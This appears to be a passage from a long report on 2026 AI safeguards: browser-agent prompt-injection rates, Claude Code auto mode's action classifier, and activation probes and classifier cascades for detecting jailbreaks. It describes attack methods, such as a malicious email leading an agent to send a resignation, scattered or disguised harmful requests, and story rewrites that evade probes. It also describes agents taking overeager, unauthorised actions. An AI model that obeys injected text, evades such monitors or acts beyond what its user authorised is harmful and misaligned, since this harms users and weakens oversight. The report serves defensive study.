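| 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | 0% (Claude Opus 5), 0.3% (Claude Fable 5) |

The November figure comes from an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques known to work. Most of the improvement that month came from better safeguards around the model. With the old safeguards, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 7.6%, barely below the 8.0% with none. Anthropic warned that even a rate of 1% was a meaningful risk. If an attacker's text reached 10,000 agents and worked on 1.4% of them, it would harm 140 people.

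Anthropic changed the test, so the column doesn't show a single trend. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company retired its earlier test after no attack succeeded against its newest models, and switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. On this harder test, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 succeeded. The November product was therefore much easier to attack than 1.4% suggested, at least for a skilled person. The current zero may also look optimistic when someone writes a harder test.

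Results within the new test are still good evidence of progress. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Adding probes that scan web content and a classifier that checks actions reduced the rate for Opus 5 to zero. Anthropic said the few successful attacks against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic also removed most of the confirmations at general availability. Claude now carries out actions that a classifier labels safe and consistent with the request, although users can switch back to approving actions manually. The classifier can be given the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check, so users who want fewer interruptions give up some privacy.

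### Atlas and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) described two safeguards: a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which keeps the user involved while the agent operates on sensitive sites. Within days of the release, people were posting examples of prompt injections that worked against Atlas.

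OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before committing to an attack, this model can try it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack several times. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI a chance to find weaknesses first. In one simulated attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

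OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users by 22 December. Unlike Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it published no attack success rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge how much safer Atlas became. The company said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It advised users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to take whatever action their email requires, which shifts part of the work back to them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the way fraudsters manipulate people. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will have trouble catching a polite email that gives a believable reason for its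 request.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, restricts or switches off features through which stolen data could leave, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the affected features as live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so a hostile page can't make it send a request to the attacker's server.

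OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company recommends it for people such as executives and security teams and says most users don't need it, which is reasonable given how much of the product it removes. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, approved of the fixed restrictions because no AI system decides whether to apply them. He also inferred from the setting that ChatGPT without it doesn't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data. OpenAI comes close to conceding this with the "Elevated Risk" label it now puts on some network features, including internet access for its coding agent Codex.

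Lockdown Mode gives stronger protection against data theft than training can, but it doesn't prevent hostile text from distorting an answer.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents reach the limits of approval requests sooner than other products because a single task can involve hundreds of commands. Claude Code used to ask by default before every command and file change. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

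A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, an attentive user will approve about 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when a request seems worth reading. But about 48% of active command-line users had set rules that let Claude run any or nearly any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

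Anthropic's earlier answer was a sandbox, added to Claude Code in October 2025. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to a restricted part of the computer, so the user needn't approve each one. Like Lockdown Mode, it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Anthropic calls it safe but laborious, because users have to configure every new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that if the sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

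### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most approval requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for Team customers, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo changes. The classifier checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and leans towards blocking. Only actions the filter flags go to a second stage, where the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

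The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. As with Chrome's critic, text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach it directly. The agent also can't influence its decisions with a claim such as "the user already approved this". When Anthropic tried showing the classifier more, it became worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the actions caught the most, but also blocked things users had plainly requested. A drawback of the restricted view is that if the agent proposes to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

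Anthropic measured both kinds of error before launch.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. If an agent attempted 100,000 actions that needed checking, and ten of them were dangerous, the full system would stop about eight of the ten and also block about 400 harmless actions. The fast filter alone would stop nine, but it would block about 8,500 harmless ones.

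Even with both stages, only about 2% of the blocks in this example are correct. Auto mode limits the disruption from wrong blocks by telling the agent the reason for each block, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task without the user noticing. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

### Whether to accept the misses

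The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

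Anthropic argued that whether the rate was acceptable depended on the alternative. Stopping 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, and Anthropic said that auto mode was meant for these users. It is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

In August, the company argued that auto mode is safer than manual review. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

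This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, though it probably exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a customer's data. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", while the classifier is known to be weak on commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't authorise them. Anthropic published no new miss rate for real cases of that kind. Still, human reviewers would have to do many times better on real projects to match the classifier.

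Data from real use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

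Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by planting artificial attacks in real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more credible. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also paid, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. But with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. The Trajectory Labs test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated the Codex mode.

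On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the classifier's computing costs, and added a category of actions, such as sending code or passwords to outsiders, that the classifier is designed never to approve. It kept the mode opt-in for Enterprise and API customers to give their administrators time to review it. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most other Claude apps the following week.

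Making auto mode the default changes who is exposed to its misses. In March, these users had opted in, many presumably to avoid having no checks at all. Since August, they have also included careful reviewers who never set a preference. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and they can return to manual approval through a menu if they know auto mode is on.

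## Cheaper detection with probes and cascades (January 2026)

Claude Code's auto mode calls a separate language model to check an agent's riskier actions, which adds to the cost of running it. Cost had already been a problem for Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak classifiers, which increased the compute needed to run the model by an estimated 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described a cheaper method. Both companies screen all traffic with a probe, which scores numbers that the guarded model has already computed. They send only a small share of the traffic to a language model for a closer check.

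### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which depend on that token and everything before it. A probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful content. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the basic version as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the activations of one layer.

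The probe multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose a token had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had set their weights to 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and the constant to −0.5. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which σ converts to a 73% probability of harm.

A single token is weak evidence, because "kill" may score high even in a question about stopping a computer program. The probe therefore averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. If five tokens score −2, −2, 5, −2 and −2, the highest score is 5 but the average is −0.6. The system acts only if the average exceeds a threshold the team chose.

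Probes take very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. A business that uses a model through an API usually can't see its activations, so it depends on the developer to supply the probe.

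### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. In further tests, attackers got past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

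Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. This required no new training method, because the existing input classifier could already do this.

Paid testers then tried to get both systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The old design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

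### Adding a cheaper first check

To reduce compute, the team built a cascade. A classifier about a third of the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. The team could accept many false alarms from the small classifier, since a flag from it only triggered a second check.

If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, this cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

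and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Making the main classifier cheaper would therefore hardly help, whereas a nearly free first stage would remove most of the cost.

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer version of Haiku and more efficient software, which would have helped any design, accounted for a factor of 3. The cascade itself accounted for the remaining factor of roughly 2.

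### Training a probe on unfinished answers

A probe can serve as a first stage that adds almost no compute, but it has to classify an answer before the answer is complete. Anthropic's training data has labels only for whole exchanges. If an answer opens with a harmless paragraph on the history of chemistry and ends with instructions for a weapon, the whole exchange is labeled harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the history as well.

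Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. During training, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

*z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They also weighted the error at each position by how harmful the probe considered it:

loss = sum over *t* of *a*ₜ × error(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)), with *a*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / sum over all positions of exp(*z*)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the harmless opening has an average score of −4 and the instructions have a score of 3. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.0, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. With the new weights, the opening counts for less than 0.1% of the total and the loss is about 0.05, so the probe isn't penalised for that correct score. If the whole exchange were harmless, the score of 3 would get almost all the weight and the loss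 would be about 3. The probe therefore learns to avoid confident false alarms, which matters because a single flag ends the answer.

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the method Sharma and colleagues had used, which trained on the highest score so far. Reading all layers also cut the attack success rate, to about 1.4%. In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the software stores only one number between tokens.

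The probe stopped attacks about as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. That is a serious weakness in a filter that had already annoyed biologists.

### Combining the two scores

Anthropic's final design uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the conversation. The system then combines both scores:

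final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for stopping an answer is 0, and a question about vaccine research gets a probe score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives it 1, the final score is 1.55 and the answer stops.

Keeping the probe's score in the second stage makes sense if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the attack data, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the two stopped more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which slightly inflates the result. But equal weights worked nearly as well for this pair, so the advantage doesn't depend on careful tuning.

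From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the whole system uses about 0.055 on the scale above, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This explains the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

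Anthropic's post about the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper's figure includes all flagged queries, harmful or not. The two rates are probably close because harmful requests are so rare, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct.

### Comparing the four systems

The table gives the results for the four systems. The ranges in the fourth column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming that attempts are independent.

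| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | High-risk failures / attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

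The 40-fold saving in compute that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise is relative to the exchange classifier, their most compute-intensive design. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Newer models and faster software account for a factor of about 3, so the new design itself accounts for roughly a factor of 10. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The share would be higher for a smaller model, because the Haiku classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it monitors.

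The final system reduced refusals by about a third, from the 0.073% Anthropic measured when it ran its version of the previous generation on live traffic to 0.05%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, which was only a rough estimate, from the 2025 study, of the increase in refusals. The final system also refused more than either intermediate system. Its rate was 0.014 percentage points higher than the two-stage cascade's, which would mean 140 more refusals per million exchanges. Part of that difference may come from the traffic, since the systems ran at different times.

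There were too few failures to support the ranking. If the final system were as vulnerable as the previous generation, it would average 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, but it would have one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage cascade, it would have one or none about half the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in their favour about one time in 20, so judging prompt and answer together probably helped.

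Even these calculations overstate the certainty, because the attempts weren't independent. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many must have been slight variations on one idea. The conditions also changed between systems. The four systems guarded three different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers the old questions to practise on. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier, which counts in the newer systems' favour.

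Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but expert attackers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks for the final system.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to separate from legitimate work, because a security engineer checking code for weaknesses and an attacker looking for them may ask almost the same question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares many probe designs. The probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from a layer in the middle of the model.

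The researchers trained most probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which hid a harmful request among whole collections of computer code. A linear probe that averages over the entire prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless tokens vastly outnumbered the harmful ones. For example, if 200 harmful tokens each score 5 and all other tokens score −1, the average for a 400-token prompt is 2, which is clearly suspicious. For a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

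Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. One design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the maximum over short averages:

score = max over *t* of [ (α*v* summed over the ten tokens up to *t*) / (α summed over the same ten tokens) ]

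For each token, the probe learns to compute *v*, an estimate of how harmful the token is, and α, how much it should count. A harmful passage can raise the score wherever it appears, but a single odd token usually can't.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
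| Learned weights, average over the prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Google could surely afford this once, but the cost matters more when a team retrains the probe for each new model or compares many designs. Kramár and colleagues trained most designs 100 times from different random starting points. They tried about 2,500 more designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. AlphaEvolve also arrived at designs based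 on a maximum.

The linear probe with a running average resembles the one Anthropic uses, but Anthropic's version reads every layer and was trained with a different loss function, so the high false alarm rate here is weak evidence of how Anthropic's probe would perform. Anthropic truncated the exchanges in its own probe analysis to 20,000 tokens, so that analysis doesn't show how its probe handles prompts 45 times longer.

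### Putting a price on each error

No probe was best on every kind of prompt, so Kramár and colleagues needed a way to weigh one error against another. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise

weighted error = (sum of *w* × error rate) / (sum of *w*)

The weight *w* was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. With these weights, a change that raises false alarms on ordinary requests by one percentage point is worth making only if it cuts misses by more than ten points. For look-alikes, the threshold is 0.4 points.

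These numbers reflect a decision that a programmer who never asks about security should almost never trigger the filter, while a security professional will trigger it now and then. Even with a weight of 50, the formula allows many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack. Raising the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests by one percentage point adds about 1,000 wrong flags per 100,000 requests, while cutting the miss rate by ten points catches only 0.1 more attacks on average. The formula treats these two changes as equal, so it accepts 10,000 wrong flags for each extra attack caught.

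Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. The table shows how the change affected the selected design.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security look-alikes wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
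| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

The change roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false alarms on both ordinary requests and look-alikes. No experiment can determine which column is better, because that depends on how much harm an attack would do and what happens to a flagged request. The people responsible for the product have to answer both questions.

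The weights also affect which detector appears best. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.38% for the best probe of any kind. These totals match the individual error rates only if each miss rate has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. A weight of 5 would put the selected probe further behind, at about 4.2% compared with 3.1% for Flash. The probe still performs very well for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

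### Sending only doubtful cases to Flash

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds, unlike Anthropic's. If the probe's score is very low, the system treats the request as harmless, and if the score is very high, it flags the request without further checks. Only requests with scores in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This avoids calling Gemini on obvious attacks, but it leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms uncorrected.

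Kramár and colleagues report that such a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. That cost implies that about 2% of requests go to Flash, assuming they are of average length. For the version with the lowest error, they give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. At 8%, the cost would be closer to one-twelfth that of Flash alone.

The saving in cost is much better established than any gain in accuracy over Flash. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the methods. The intervals for the probes reflect only how much results vary between training runs, not the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, and some groups of prompts were small (the published rates for multi-message look-alikes correspond to whole numbers out of 61). The team also plotted the results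 of many threshold settings on the test data, so the best point on the curve probably looks slightly better than it would on new data.

The cascade doesn't solve the problem of attackers who adapt. To test this, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of a story, and kept a rewrite only if the guarded model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other research suggesting that this may be impossible. Using the probe first can make the problem worse in one respect, because requests it scores very low never reach the stronger model.

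Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They published no flag rates from live use, so outsiders can't compare the product with Anthropic's.

### Probes in later products and independent tests

Other launches in 2026 used probes. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, Anthropic used them with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible cyber misuse in real time. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor that model for three categories of cyber activity.

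OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They can pause a suspicious answer while it is being written so that a separate reasoning model can decide whether to release it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a report by DeepLearning.AI. A false alarm from a classifier should then delay the answer rather than block it. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards still create friction for harmless users. It kept the same safeguards for the versions of Sol and Luna it released in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

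Independent research mostly uses small open models, so its error rates don't carry over to these products, but it reveals weaknesses that a product team should test for. For example, a probe may learn to detect a prompt's topic instead of whether it is harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless requests. A probe on a middle layer did much better, blocking 89% of plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts adapted to get past safeguards. So some probes are easy to evade. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output, and this may be true of its own probe, which learned from many disguised attacks.

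Thresholds may not carry over to new traffic either. The middle-layer probe flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless prompts in another test. This is a good reason for a shadow deployment like Anthropic's.

Agents add a further difficulty because a probe may check them many times during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how the errors accumulate. If each check has a false positive rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

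1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of interrupting a session, ten checks have a 40% chance of interrupting it at least once. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, a session of 50 exchanges would have a 2.5% chance of an interruption. In practice, alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer users would be affected, but some of them repeatedly.

Gao also tested probes on an agent exposed to prompt injection. Thresholds meant to cause false alarms in at most 10% of tasks caused them in 19–20%. One probe usually gave unsafe attempts higher scores than safe ones, yet detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant for a 5% false alarm rate. The test counted ten attempts at each task together, which is stricter than a single run, and had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned. Still, the results show that developers need to measure a probe's errors at the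 threshold their product will use, even if the probe ranks cases well.

Some of these weaknesses look fixable. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) traces many false alarms to the training data. Adding clean counterparts of the attack examples to that data cut false alarms on such counterparts from 57% to 22% in applications the probe had seen in training. False alarms also fell in new applications. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) builds on Tillman and Mossing's finding that a probe does better on unfamiliar data if the model first reads an instruction describing what to look for. Its system adds the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's working state, reads the activations once and discards the copy, so the user's conversation doesn't change.

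Outside research also supports pairing a probe with a text classifier. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier, caught 28.9%. Llama Guard did far better on harmful requests in ordinary conversation, catching 97.4% to the probe's 64.7%. Both had false positive rates of 3–4%, which is far too high for a filter that blocks answers by itself but tolerable in the first stage of a cascade.

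### The handoff to engineers

A researcher can train a linear probe quickly on a small computer once the activations are available. Running the probe in a product requires changing the software that serves the model, so that it reads the activations while the model writes the answer, calls the second classifier at the right moment and stops the answer before the user sees too much.

Cunningham and colleagues' paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, lists three people for probe development and 15 for infrastructure and monitoring, including two who also worked on the probe. Seven researchers wrote Google DeepMind's paper, and they thank 15 members of a separate team, Gemini Introspection, for work on adding probes to the live product. Some of these people may have contributed only briefly, so the counts are a rough guide to the work involved. But in both cases the researchers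 had colleagues with access to the serving software and time to change it, which the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study seldom had.

The number of layers a probe reads also affected the engineers' work. Google DeepMind's probes read a single layer, so the team could store the activations on disk and try new designs quickly on small machines. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, which produces far more data. Moving that data took longer than computing it again, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend regenerating the activations during training.

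They also list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, because they found during development that software bugs could act as jailbreaks, as one did in the 2025 prototype.

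## Claude Fable 5 and visible fallback (June–August 2026)

Anthropic's earlier jailbreak classifiers stopped the answer when they flagged a request. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it instead used fallback, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged request.

Fallback let Anthropic sell a kind of model it had considered too dangerous for general use. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some of those safeguards removed. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*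 (2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

But those safeguards were unfinished. Anthropic had set them to catch too much so that it could launch sooner, and planned to narrow them afterwards. It later said that waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users got most of the model's abilities earlier, but people working in the screened subjects had to put up with false positives in the meantime.

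### What happened to a flagged request

The visible safeguards covered three domains at launch. In cybersecurity, they screened for attempts to exploit software flaws and for other parts of an attack, such as moving from one hacked computer to the next. In biology and chemistry, they sent most requests to Opus. They also screened for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

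The safeguards expanded most in biology. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Fable kept that filter. The company now also worried about well-funded attackers whose research might look ordinary, and about models' growing ability to do real scientific work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the safety tests for both versions. In it, the company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

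In Claude's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus automatically. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. With ChatGPT's router for emotional conversations, users had to ask which model was answering. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same safeguard again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

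By default, businesses that call Fable through the API receive a reason for the refusal and a category instead of an answer when a request is flagged. They can write their own code to try another model or switch on a fallback at Anthropic's end. The refusal arrives with a success status code, so a program that only checks for error codes may treat it as an empty answer.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, and may have trouble finding out what caused it.

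### "Less than 5% of sessions"

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% Anthropic had reported in January for its probe-based classifiers. The 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged in shadow mode by a system that covered only weapons questions. The 5% is an upper limit on the share of Fable 5 sessions in which at least one request, in any domain, visibly fell back. Both figures include correct flags, so neither is a false positive rate.

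Suppose Fable's classifiers also flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The share of sessions with at least one flag can't be larger than the average number of flags per session, so

share of sessions affected ≤ average exchanges per session × share of exchanges flagged

At the January rate, at most 0.5% of sessions would be affected if each had ten exchanges. To reach 5%, the average session would need at least 100 exchanges, which is plausible for a coding agent but not for ordinary chat. If sessions average ten exchanges, reaching 5% would require the classifiers to flag at least 0.5% of exchanges, ten times the January rate.

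Both figures can therefore be true, and "less than 5%" is too loose to contradict the other figure. But Fable's classifiers covered far more subjects than the January system, so they probably flagged a larger share of exchanges.

The average also doesn't show who was affected. If one session in 50 belonged to a biologist and all of those sessions fell back, biologists would account for two of the five percentage points, and the rate for everyone else would be about 3%.

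### A safeguard users couldn't see

The original system card described another safeguard for requests about building frontier language models, such as designing their training infrastructure. Fable would still answer these requests, but less capably, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user.

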